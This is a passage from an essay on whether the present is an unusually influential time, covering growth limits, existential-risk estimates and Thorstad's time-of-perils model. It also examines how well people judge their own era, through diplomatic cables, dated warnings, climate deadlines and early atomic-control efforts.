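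The moral half of the argument has a weakness that the scientific half lacks. We judge the past by our own values, so a history that ends with us is bound to look like progress. The European of 1600 would have seen the same four centuries as a decline into godlessness, and would have been horrified to learn who received the bequest. Extrapolating the trend therefore assumes that future values will be better by our standards, when history guarantees only that they will be different.

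### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen finds it odd that influence should rise over time, since earlier people can affect everything that later people do, but later people cannot affect what earlier people did. The claim can be true only because MacAskill measures influence by the expected good of direct spending, and Mogensen thinks that definition is unclear at the points where the argument depends on it.

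One problem is that the expected good of an act depends on whose beliefs are used to estimate it. MacAskill uses ours. By that standard, a past person's ignorance did not make their opportunities any smaller. A rich merchant in 1600 could have paid a physician to test whether cowpox protects people from smallpox, nearly two centuries before Edward Jenner did it. Judged by what we know, this was an excellent opportunity, and the only obstacle was that the merchant would never have thought of it. Mistaken moral views also make people less likely to choose the best act without making that act any less good.

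Mogensen describes a solution he finds plausible, which he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. We would use a past person's beliefs to work out what they would have chosen if they had been trying to do the most good, then use our own beliefs to judge how much good that choice would have done. The merchant, for example, might have endowed a monastery. This fits what MacAskill says about 1600.

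He is less satisfied with the line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts both saving money and using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists as investment, yet he treats shaping the values of 1600 through religious institutions as a possible case of direct influence. It is unclear why recruiting altruists should be investment if spreading a durable moral belief is not. All longtermist work would be investment under the natural definition, using resources now for a distant payoff, because longtermists do everything for distant payoffs. The question of whether to spend or invest would then disappear.

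Mogensen's last objection is that MacAskill tracks the wrong quantity. A giver choosing between spending and investing needs to know which does more good at that moment, and a rising trend in one of them does not settle this. Suppose a unit spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1920 and 100 today, and a unit invested at each date did exactly as much. The good done by direct spending would have risen steeply, but a giver today would still have no reason to prefer saving.

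Saving isn't necessarily better just because spending does more good over time, but a counterexample is harder to construct than it looks. If spending did ten times as much good in 1920 as in 1600, a giver in 1600 whose money reached 1920 intact would have done ten times as much good by investing it. Spending and investing could be equally good only if thieves, governments or trustees with other aims took at least nine-tenths of such money along the way. So the rising trend does favour saving, provided that bequests usually survive and still serve their purpose. MacAskill points out that Trammell's model accounts separately for the worst loss, by discounting the future for the yearly chance that humanity dies out or somebody locks in their values. If that chance is high enough, a giver could be right to spend now even if the trend is real.

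### One planet

MacAskill also gives two arguments that this period does differ from others, and thinks both fairly strong. The first is that everyone now lives on one planet. If humanity settles other stars, nearly all the people who ever live will belong to a civilisation of many planets, and we will have lived in a short and unusual early stage.

That stage could be influential for several reasons. One disaster can reach everybody. The world's population and wealth are tiny compared with those of an interstellar civilisation, so a given sum is an unusually large share of the total. Messages reach almost anyone almost at once, whereas light takes over four years to get to the nearest star and 100,000 to cross the galaxy. An idea or an institution can therefore still spread to all of humanity, which may never be possible again.

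MacAskill doubts, however, that living on a single planet adds much danger. He puts the yearly risk of a collision with a large asteroid at about one in 100 million. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and many mammal species survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The people most worried about extinction fear a hostile superintelligent AI, which could reach a second planet too.

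MacAskill also thinks humanity could stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even a civilisation spread through the solar system would be easy for one group to influence, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. Being on one planet may make us more influential than people a million years from now, but it gives us no advantage over people in the year 3000.

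### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument for thinking the present unusually influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support about 10¹⁹ times today's world output, which is implausible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reaches the same conclusion in *This Can't Go On* (2021). He calculates that after 8,200 years of 2% growth, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky uses a larger estimate of the number of atoms, which would reduce MacAskill's figure to a still implausible 10¹⁶ or so.

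The calculation goes back to a 2009 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. *The future of growth*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes Hanson as assuming that the economy would keep doubling every fifteen years, which would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰ over 10,000 years.

Some readers objected that people might keep finding ways to improve life without using more matter, and Karnofsky addressed this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Ord had raised a related doubt in a comment on Hanson's post, and a reader quoted the comment in the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*. Physicists conjecture that a region of space can hold only finitely many distinguishable states, but even if they are right, the limit could be far higher than Hanson assumed.

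Energy sets a stricter limit. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use grew at 2% a year, it would need the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500 years, and waste heat would boil the Earth's surface water in a little over 400. Economies can grow without using more energy, though. The American economy did so for about twenty years before MacAskill wrote, growing by roughly 50%. Still, avoiding both limits for 8,000 years would take an extraordinary kind of wealth, so today's growth rate is almost certainly temporary.

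MacAskill suggests that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to our being among the most influential 10,000 years. One reason to expect influential times to coincide with fast growth is that, if particular inventions decide humanity's fate, a society that invents quickly is more likely to come upon one of them in any given century.

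But a 10% chance of a decisive period, spread evenly over 10,000 years, comes to 1 in 5,000 for any particular twenty years. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris), he distinguished the claim that one very short period settles most of the future from the claim that we are living in that period. Growth is some evidence that a decisive period will come in the next few millennia, but hardly any evidence that it is this decade. Fast change may reduce the influence of people who plan far ahead, since long projects work best when the world stays much the same.

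### Could growth speed up again?

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* belongs to a series of essays on the idea that this could be the most important century. If growth at today's rate can last only about 82 more centuries, this must be one of the roughly 80 fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, unless the economy repeatedly shrinks and recovers. This conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about AI. Karnofsky sees three ways for growth to end: it could fade away, a catastrophe could reverse it, or it could accelerate until it hits the limits.

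If growth accelerated, the exceptional period would be much shorter. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years before running out of atoms, and one that doubled every month could do so for at most about twenty. The growth argument supports a period of decades rather than millennia only if growth becomes this explosive.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) asked whether to expect a new, faster mode of economic growth. He fitted estimates of world output over the past two million years with three successive modes, each with a steady growth rate. In his preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. Each new mode was well over a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode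 sped up growth by as much again, the economy would double about every two weeks.

Hanson's dates are much looser. When he assumed that each mode lasts through a similar amount of growth, the next was due in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120. He also tested his method by predicting the century after 1900 from earlier data only. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold increase in output, against an actual 37-fold increase, and dated the takeover by industry to 2060. With all the data, it dated that takeover to 2020. We can now check the 2020 date, because the growth rate at takeover should be halfway between the old rate and the new. The world economy should therefore have been doubling about every thirteen years by 2020, but at its actual growth rate of 3.5% a year, it doubles every twenty.

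The main alternative to Hanson's account is a model in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets bigger. David Roodman fitted such a model for Open Philanthropy in 2020, and according to Karnofsky, extrapolating it leads to infinite output this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth possible before limits apply. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar model to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson notes that such forecasts became a notorious warning against taking a model too literally.

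Both accounts rest on very poor data. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces the standard population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, which Hanson's output series also uses, to a single speculative paragraph in an old book. Garfinkel found no reliable evidence that growth sped up steadily before the industrial revolution, and thought that a single jump around that time fitted at least as well. One commenter replied that discarding bad data removes evidence on both sides, and that smooth acceleration is the simpler theory and fits the figures since 1500 much better than Hanson's separate modes.

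The dispute may matter less to this question than it seems. According to Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, nobody disputes that the modern period is far shorter and faster than what came before. Growth has sped up enormously at least once, so it could do so again, but two or three past transitions are too few to show whether the next one will come in twenty years or two hundred. Predicting the timing requires evidence about the particular technology that would cause the next transition.

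### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's objection

Another reason to think the present unusual is the time of perils claim, that humanity has only recently become able to destroy itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He estimated the risk at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that nuclear risk had risen, climate risk had fallen, and the risks from AI and pandemics had changed in mixed ways, but that no figure had moved far.

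These estimates are Ord's own careful judgements, and he rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten. They also assume that people will take the dangers seriously. If people carry on as usual, he thinks the total risk is about twice as high. The difference between the two totals is a better guide to our influence than the one in six, because it is his guess at how much people can change the risk.

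It is tempting to conclude that the higher the risk, the more valuable it is to reduce it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the opposite is true unless the danger will soon pass. David Thorstad, a philosopher, starts from a simple model that Ord had used. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

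*v*(1−*r*) + *v*(1−*r*)² + *v*(1−*r*)³ + ... = *v*(1−*r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20% in every century, this comes to 4*v*. If this century's risk fell by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and later risks stayed the same, the chance of surviving this century would rise by two percentage points. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus 4*v* for later ones, so the gain would be 2% of 5*v*, or 0.1*v*.

That result is the same when the risk is lower. At 2% a century, surviving this century is worth 50*v*, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth removes only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. If removing one percentage point is as easy when the risk is large as when it is small, higher risk makes the work less valuable, because removing a point gains 0.05*v* at 20% and 0.5*v* at 2%.

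Reducing this century's risk is worth much more if the danger later passes. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. The future after this century is then worth 999*v*, so surviving this century is worth 1,000*v* and the expected value of the future is 800*v*. Cutting this century's risk by the same tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains 2% of 1,000*v*, or 20*v*, which is 200 times as much as before.

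The length of the dangerous period matters as much as how safe the world is afterwards. The table shows the gain from the same cut in risk under different assumptions about both. All the figures follow from Thorstad's formula, and he gives the ones for dangerous periods of two centuries or more himself.

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
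| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The person who faces it for a weekend should do almost anything to improve the odds. The person who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

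He also considers a case where the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one and the twentieth 400 times. The one-tenth cut in risk then gains 4.5*v* at a constant risk of 20% and 495*v* at 2%, so pessimism about risk lowers the gain by more than it did before.

Reducing the risk is still worthwhile. A gain of 0.1*v* is worth ten years of life for the whole of humanity, and hardly any other project could match it. Thorstad denies only that even a minute reduction in risk must outweigh everything else. A project that cuts the risk by a trillionth of its size gains a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

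### Evidence that the danger will pass

A drop in risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction, and on Ord's figures natural causes alone account for a tenth of the remaining risk. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a drop. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord both hope. Thorstad objects that neither explains how, and considers the example of unity, one of the virtues Ord wants humanity to acquire. Several countries have at least a twentieth of the world's people. If one of their governments cared about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, well short of what a 200-fold drop needs.

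The second reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model. Climate economists have suggested that pollution rises as a country develops and falls once it is rich, because extra consumption then matters less to people and they have more to lose. Aschenbrenner applies this idea to existential risk, which in his model rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety goods. A society that allocates its workers and scientists well moves more of them into safety as it gets richer. Under a range of assumptions, the risk climbs for a time, possibly for centuries, and then falls towards zero.

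Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he has two main doubts. First, most people who fear extinction fear new technology, not consumption, and technology drives the safety sector too. Research on deflecting asteroids, for example, could also help somebody steer one towards Earth, which is why Ord opposes it. Second, real societies do not divide their resources well. Safety from extinction benefits the whole world and all later generations, so each country would rather let others pay for it. Even if the model is right, the gain from cutting the risk now falls from 20*v* to about 8*v* if the climb lasts five centuries at 20% risk per century.

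The third reason is space settlement. It would protect people against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. Thorstad allows that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years of warning before a catastrophe reached its other systems, but that is many millennia away, and the bottom row of the table shows how so long a wait affects the argument. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) shares the worry that new risks seem to keep appearing, and that removing them one at a time will not be enough without some fundamental change.

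Recent history gives limited and mixed evidence on whether people learn from danger. Ord credits climate policy with steering emissions away from the worst projections. He separates this from the finding that the climate is less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, which was good news but not the result of human action. Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year, when experts had expected at least two. Yet the pandemic, which Ord calls a warning shot, led to disappointingly little spending on defence against the next one, and the public unity of the early months soon gave way to political quarrels. Ord thinks lasting safety will need new norms, treaties and institutions that will take decades to build. On this evidence, a fall in risk over a few generations is possible, but a 200-fold fall within one century would be remarkable.

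### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's critics answer that people need not believe the danger will pass, only that there is a fair chance it will. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that his conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never get the risk down to almost nothing. The model supports this. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in 100 million after this century. In the second case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains two million *v*. Weighted by its 1% probability, that is 20,000*v*, far more than the 0.1*v* from the first case.

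The answer works only for someone willing to act on a 1% possibility over a 99% one. Many people are willing to at 1%, as when they insure a house. The difficulty grows as the probability shrinks, because high enough stakes can always make up for a lower probability. MacAskill listed how to handle such cases among the questions he considered unsolved.

A second reply does not rely on tiny probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either way about whether humanity will last a billion years. It adds that the risk may be constant but much lower than Thorstad supposes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that too high by a factor of at least ten. Someone who finds the two equally credible should settle on a long-run rate much closer to Ng's. Humanity has almost no chance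 of lasting 10,000 years at Stern's rate and about a 37% chance at a tenth of that rate, so nearly all of the 18% average comes from Ng's estimate.

This second reply preserves the value of preventing extinction but gives up the time of perils. If the risk is low and constant, cutting the next century's risk by a tenth would be worth almost as much as cutting this century's by a tenth, so a donor would have no reason to hurry. Only the first reply, which allows a chance that the risk is high now and will fall, makes this century uniquely important.

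Thorstad sets aside one way existential risk could fall quickly. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single actor able to manage every other threat. That could happen much faster than space settlement or a general growth in wisdom. But it relies on AI, which accounts for more than half of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk, and an actor with that much power could also make its own values permanent. People who expect the perils to end this way are therefore also predicting a value lock-in.

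## How well people judge the importance of their own time

People who expect AI to end the time of perils, or to make somebody's values permanent, are judging the importance of their own time. How far to trust them depends partly on how often people in ordinary times have thought theirs was decisive. In a 2019 post, MacAskill guessed that strong-looking but false evidence that a period is decisive would appear in one century out of a hundred. Better evidence comes from a test of whether diplomats could tell which of their own reports historians would later care about, and from public warnings whose predicted dates have passed.

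### Danto's ideal chronicler

The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that nobody can know the full significance of an event while it is happening. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything as soon as it happens, remembers all earlier history and can reason about it without limit. In 1618 this chronicler could describe every detail of the revolt in Bohemia, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on when the war ended. Historians constantly describe events by their later consequences, which the chronicler does not yet know.

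Danto's argument rules out certainty about the importance of one's own time, but not good guesses. The storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789 owes much of its importance to later events, including a change in ideas about sovereignty that shaped revolutions elsewhere. Yet within days people treated it as a legitimate act of popular revolution, and the crowds at the Berlin Wall in 1989 correctly thought they were seeing history. How often contemporaries get this right is an empirical question.

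### Two million diplomatic cables

In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues measured how well people judge the importance of their own time, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine business such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, the department's historians included only 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%, in the official record of American foreign policy for those years.

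The researchers inferred which cables the diplomats thought would matter to history from how the diplomats had marked them, since nobody had asked them directly. They read hundreds of cables closely and picked out 22 markings that suggested a cable was important or unimportant. Each marking had a weight, and a cable's score was the sum of its weights. The label "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the score, as did a secret classification. Tags for administrative business lowered it.

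The scores were informative. Of the ten highest-scoring cables, eight concerned the largest events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. Across the full set, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring to enter the official record. That is a large difference relative to the average chance of 0.09%, but historians still left out roughly 24 of every 25 cables that had looked most important.

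The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cables that the historians chose with the share of chosen cables that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1. The diplomats' markings scored 0.86 on a sample with one unchosen cable for every chosen one, 0.33 with 50 unchosen cables for every chosen one, 0.24 with 100, and 0.05 on the full set, which had 1,132.

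The rarity of important cables can produce a fall like this on its own. Suppose a method flags 80% of the important cables and only 1% of the others. In the balanced sample, nearly 99% of the cables it flags are important. In the full set, it flags about 1,400 important cables and 19,500 others, so only about 7% of its flags are right. Anyone looking for the decisive moment among thousands of ordinary ones has the same problem, even if their judgement is good.

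The researchers then built a rough stand-in for Danto's chronicler, a machine-learning model that could use each cable's text and thousands of other features. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices among them, then tested it on the cables from 1979. The historians had chosen 168 of that year's about 322,000 cables.

| Method, tested on 1979 | Cables flagged | Flagged and chosen | Chosen but missed | Bayes factor of a flag |
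|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 151 | about 43 |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 | 141 | about 300 |

The model's F1 score was 0.14, four times what the markings achieved on the same cables, but it still missed 84% of the cables the historians chose. The diplomats' worst false alarms were nearly all secret messages, such as reports of sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model gave more weight to subject. It put a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although it carried no urgent marking and was widely distributed. But among the cables the historians chose, it gave one of the lowest scores to a message about reviewing a policy against hiring gay people. Diplomats had treated that message as administrative, and scholars now see it as an important moment in the history of gay rights.

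The last column of the table is calculated from the counts. Diplomats flagged 10% of the chosen cables and 0.23% of the rest, a ratio of about 43, so an insider's sense that something matters is quite good evidence. If people's sense that their own twenty years are special were equally good evidence, it would raise a prior of 1 in 50 to nearly one half, but a prior of 1 in 100 million to only about 1 in 2 million. However, the diplomats flagged only about 1 cable in 400. If most generations believe that they live at a turning point, the belief has a Bayes factor close to 1 and is almost no evidence.

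Cables are a poor model for eras in other ways too. The test ranked single documents about one country's foreign policy, not technologies or centuries. Officials classified a cable as secret to control how it was handled, not to predict what historians would think of it. Historians also don't need every cable about the same event. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 were about the same subjects as cables it had rightly picked, and counting those as hits would raise its score to 0.24. The diplomats evidently knew that the Iranian Revolution mattered, even if their markings could not identify which papers about it historians would want. In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), Emily Erikson, a sociologist who took no part in the study, praised the test but acknowledged that its data were imperfect, for example because a few historians had decided what went into the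 record.

Historical significance also differs from influentialness, because MacAskill's definition excludes turning points that nobody could have recognised. For the hinge of history claim, the missed cables therefore matter less than the false alarms, and the markings produced 44 false alarms for every hit. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told the magazine that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present".

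### Warnings with a date

Li Si advised the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once, but he seems to have exaggerated how soon the chance would pass. He arrived in Qin in 247 BC and gave the speech within the next ten years. According to *Li Ssu*, the king then sent agents to bribe the rival lords' advisers with gold and use swords on those who refused. But according to Eno's *The Qin Dynasty* (2010), the wars that finished off the other states began in earnest only in 230 BC, and they took nine years. The opportunity therefore lasted at least seven years after the speech. Five of the rival states even allied and attacked Qin in 241 BC, and failed. Eno thinks, however, that even people who believed the end was near expected it to take a generation or two, so most of them underestimated the speed of events.

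Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Famines killed some millions of people in that decade, notably in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but the world death rate fell. The book can hardly have caused this, because India had already bought 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding Mexican wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Ehrlich's mistake was to declare that it was too late to act when successful efforts to grow more food were already under way.

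U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, was more cautious. In 1969 he said that UN members had "perhaps ten years left in which to subordinate their ancient quarrels" and form a partnership on the arms race, the environment, population growth and development. Otherwise, he feared, these problems would be "beyond our capacity to control". No such partnership existed by 1979. Population growth, then about 2% a year, has since fallen by more than half. Nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s and then shrank by more than 80%. Carbon dioxide emissions have more than doubled. The warning failed as a hard deadline on at least two of these problems, though its claim that delay would make things harder has held up well on the climate.

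*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviews 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The predicted dates of 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020.

A forecast can remain unsettled after its date has passed. In June 1989 the Associated Press reported a warning from Noel Brown, a UN environment official, that governments had ten years to deal with the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. If they had not reversed the warming trend by 2000, he said, rising seas could wipe out whole nations. The year 2000 was his deadline for action, not the date by which he expected the floods, so the fact that no nation has vanished does not show that he was wrong, though sceptics still quote the warning as a failed prophecy. It is still unknown whether the emissions of those years have doomed any low-lying country.

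Some warnings were right. John Maynard Keynes resigned from the British delegation at the Paris peace conference and argued against ruinous German reparations in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). If the victors set out to impoverish central Europe, he wrote, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp", and a war far larger than the last would follow. Such a war began twenty years later. But the French economist Étienne Mantoux, in a book published in 1946, argued that Keynes had got the economics wrong. By the late 1920s, Germany was making more steel than the same territory had made in 1913.

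According to Winston Churchill's 1948 memoir, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, also predicted that the Treaty of Versailles would fail, saying, "This is not peace. It is an armistice for twenty years." Both Foch and Keynes foresaw the disaster, but Foch thought the terms too lenient and Keynes thought them too harsh, so at most one of them can have been right about how to prevent it. A warning that comes true is much better evidence that the danger was real than that the proposed action would have averted it.

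The journalist Mark Fischetti warned in October 2001 that a major hurricane could flood New Orleans and kill thousands. Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city in 2005 and killed well over a thousand people. Fischetti based his warning on the known height of the levees and loss of the marshes that slowed storms. Like Keynes, he gave no date, which is partly why both warnings look so good now.

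### Why the record is hard to read

Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone checking past forecasts of extinction will find that they all failed. Lesser disasters leave survivors who can record a correct forecast, but a run of failures can still be likely if each forecast had a small chance of coming true. If 48 independent forecasts each had a 1% chance, there would be a 62% chance that all of them failed. If each had a 10% chance, the chance that all failed would be below 1%. A long run of failures is therefore strong evidence against people who were confident and very weak evidence against someone who gave each warning a small probability.

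The warnings people hear are also not a fair sample. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mention uncertainty have a smaller presence online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than others do. So famous warnings tend to be overconfident. People who give warnings also often have something to gain from urgency. Li Si, who had said that nothing was more shameful than a lowly position, won a post at court with his speech. We should therefore expect to hear that time is short even when it isn't, though a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain.

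People tend to remember the claims that failed badly and the ones that came true, which biases the record in both directions. Critics still cite Ehrlich's forecast because it failed so badly. Li Si's speech survives because Qin won, and a historian who knew the outcome wrote it down about a century later. Advisers who promised a losing king the chance of an age were much less likely to have biographies written about them. A fair count would include every warning from a given period, whatever the outcome, as the cable study included every surviving cable. Rode and Fischbeck's list is a step towards this for one subject.

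Psychologists have found habits of mind that could make any period feel special to those living in it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and dramatic current events come to mind easily. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. At every age, people reported changing a good deal over the past ten years and expected to change much less over the next ten. The survey asked people only about themselves, but a generation that made the same mistake about history would think that the great changes were ending in its own time.

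Some apparent false alarms may be warnings that people heeded. The best-known candidate is the warning that led to the ozone treaties. Keynes's warning about reparations may also have been heeded, but late. After 1945 the United States helped pay for West Germany's recovery instead of demanding large reparations, and there was no third war. But the presence of American and Soviet armies would also explain that, so we don't know how much credit Keynes deserves.

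### The argument over climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have argued more openly than most about whether to set deadlines at all. The deadline they argue about most came from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. It estimated that at the current rate the world would probably reach 1.5°C of warming between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later. Headlines turned this into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. The report also gave a better reason for naming 2030. Emissions needed to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by then to keep warming close to 1.5°C. This made 2030 a milestone on the way to a target, and cuts after that date would still be useful.

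A gradual loss can still produce a real deadline for a fixed target. The IPCC estimated a remaining carbon budget of about 420 billion tonnes, the amount of carbon dioxide people could still emit with a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Annual emissions were about 42 billion tonnes. If emissions immediately began falling in a straight line to zero, they would average half that level, so the budget would last twenty years. Each year of delay at current emissions would shorten the time available for the decline by two years. After five years' delay only ten years would remain, and after ten years' delay none. A target of 2°C has a larger budget and a later deadline.

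In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) concede that the countdown created urgency and helped to start a youth movement. Their main worry is that policymakers will look for ways to extend the deadline. Policymakers could redefine success to let warming pass 1.5°C for a while, provided it comes down later. They could also reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would hold temperatures down without cutting emissions but would have to continue until somebody removed the carbon. Asayama and colleagues also fear that talk of an emergency could be used to justify authoritarian government, and that people will stop believing climate scientists if the date passes without a visible catastrophe. Mike Hulme, a co-author, later told Grist that the 1.5°C goal had always been impossible, or very nearly so.

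Shorter deadlines make people more likely to act, at least in small matters. Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy (2010) gave people vouchers for a pastry shop, and 31% of those with three weeks to use them did so, compared with 6% of those with two months. Nobody can run that experiment on governments, so it is harder to tell whether urgency makes them act. The British parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and the following month the country made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. But the government's official advisers had recommended that target on scientific grounds, so the law may not have been a response to the declaration.

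Axios' *The dangers of "overshooting" the Paris climate targets* (2024) reports that Robert Watson, a former head of the IPCC, and two other British scientists defend firm limits. They argue that it is a mistake to let the world warm past the targets and rely on unproven technology to cool it later. Asayama and colleagues also worry that governments will do this, but they think a deadline tempts governments into it, while Watson's group thinks relaxing the limit does.

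A climate deadline that has passed gives some evidence of how well people judge the importance of their own time. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". It warned that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* revisited the essay in 2020, when the three years were up. Emissions dropped during the pandemic and then climbed to new records, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The essay looks right so far about the stricter Paris goal, which is to limit warming to 1.5°C. Governments kept that goal after 2020 but increasingly planned to exceed it and bring temperatures back down later, much as Asayama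 and colleagues had feared.

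## The attempt to bring atomic weapons under international control, 1945 to 1949

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of the scientists who had built them thought this monopoly would last only a few years. They wanted the government to use those years to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its own bombs. Unlike a missed climate target, this deadline was not one the government could redefine, because it depended on when another country built a bomb.

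Their warning had all four parts of a closing-window claim. They argued that the United States had something to offer in return for an agreement while it alone had the bomb, but that other countries would have bombs within a few years. After that, they believed, a nuclear arms race would be very hard to stop, and an agreement made in time would prevent it.

### The scientists' warning

The first warnings came before anyone had tested a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other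 countries could catch up within four years.

In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck, from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, sent Stimson a fuller version. The Franck Report (1945) said it would be foolish to expect secrecy to protect the United States for "more than a few years". Physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, and Soviet scientists had understood their implications by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, it argued, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and was very unlikely to have no large deposits of its own. Having more bombs than anyone else would not make Americans safe. A rival who feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first, and could hide bombs in American cities in advance.

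The Franck Report predicted that the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. Other countries would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The report therefore put great weight on the first use of the bomb. It suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island before United Nations representatives, then offering to renounce the weapon if everyone else did. It warned that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would make other countries doubt any later American offer to give it up. If an agreement looked impossible, it advised the United States to keep the bomb hidden for as long as it could, to lengthen its lead. The advice came too late. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, Stimson had told Truman on 6 June that his advisers recommended using the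 bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public. In 1946 they published *One World or None*, a book of essays that cost a dollar and, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), sold a hundred thousand copies. Time's *Science: World War III Preview* picked out the estimate that a single bomb exploding above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. In one essay, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe wrote that other countries would need about five years to make such a bomb.

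### How long the monopoly would last

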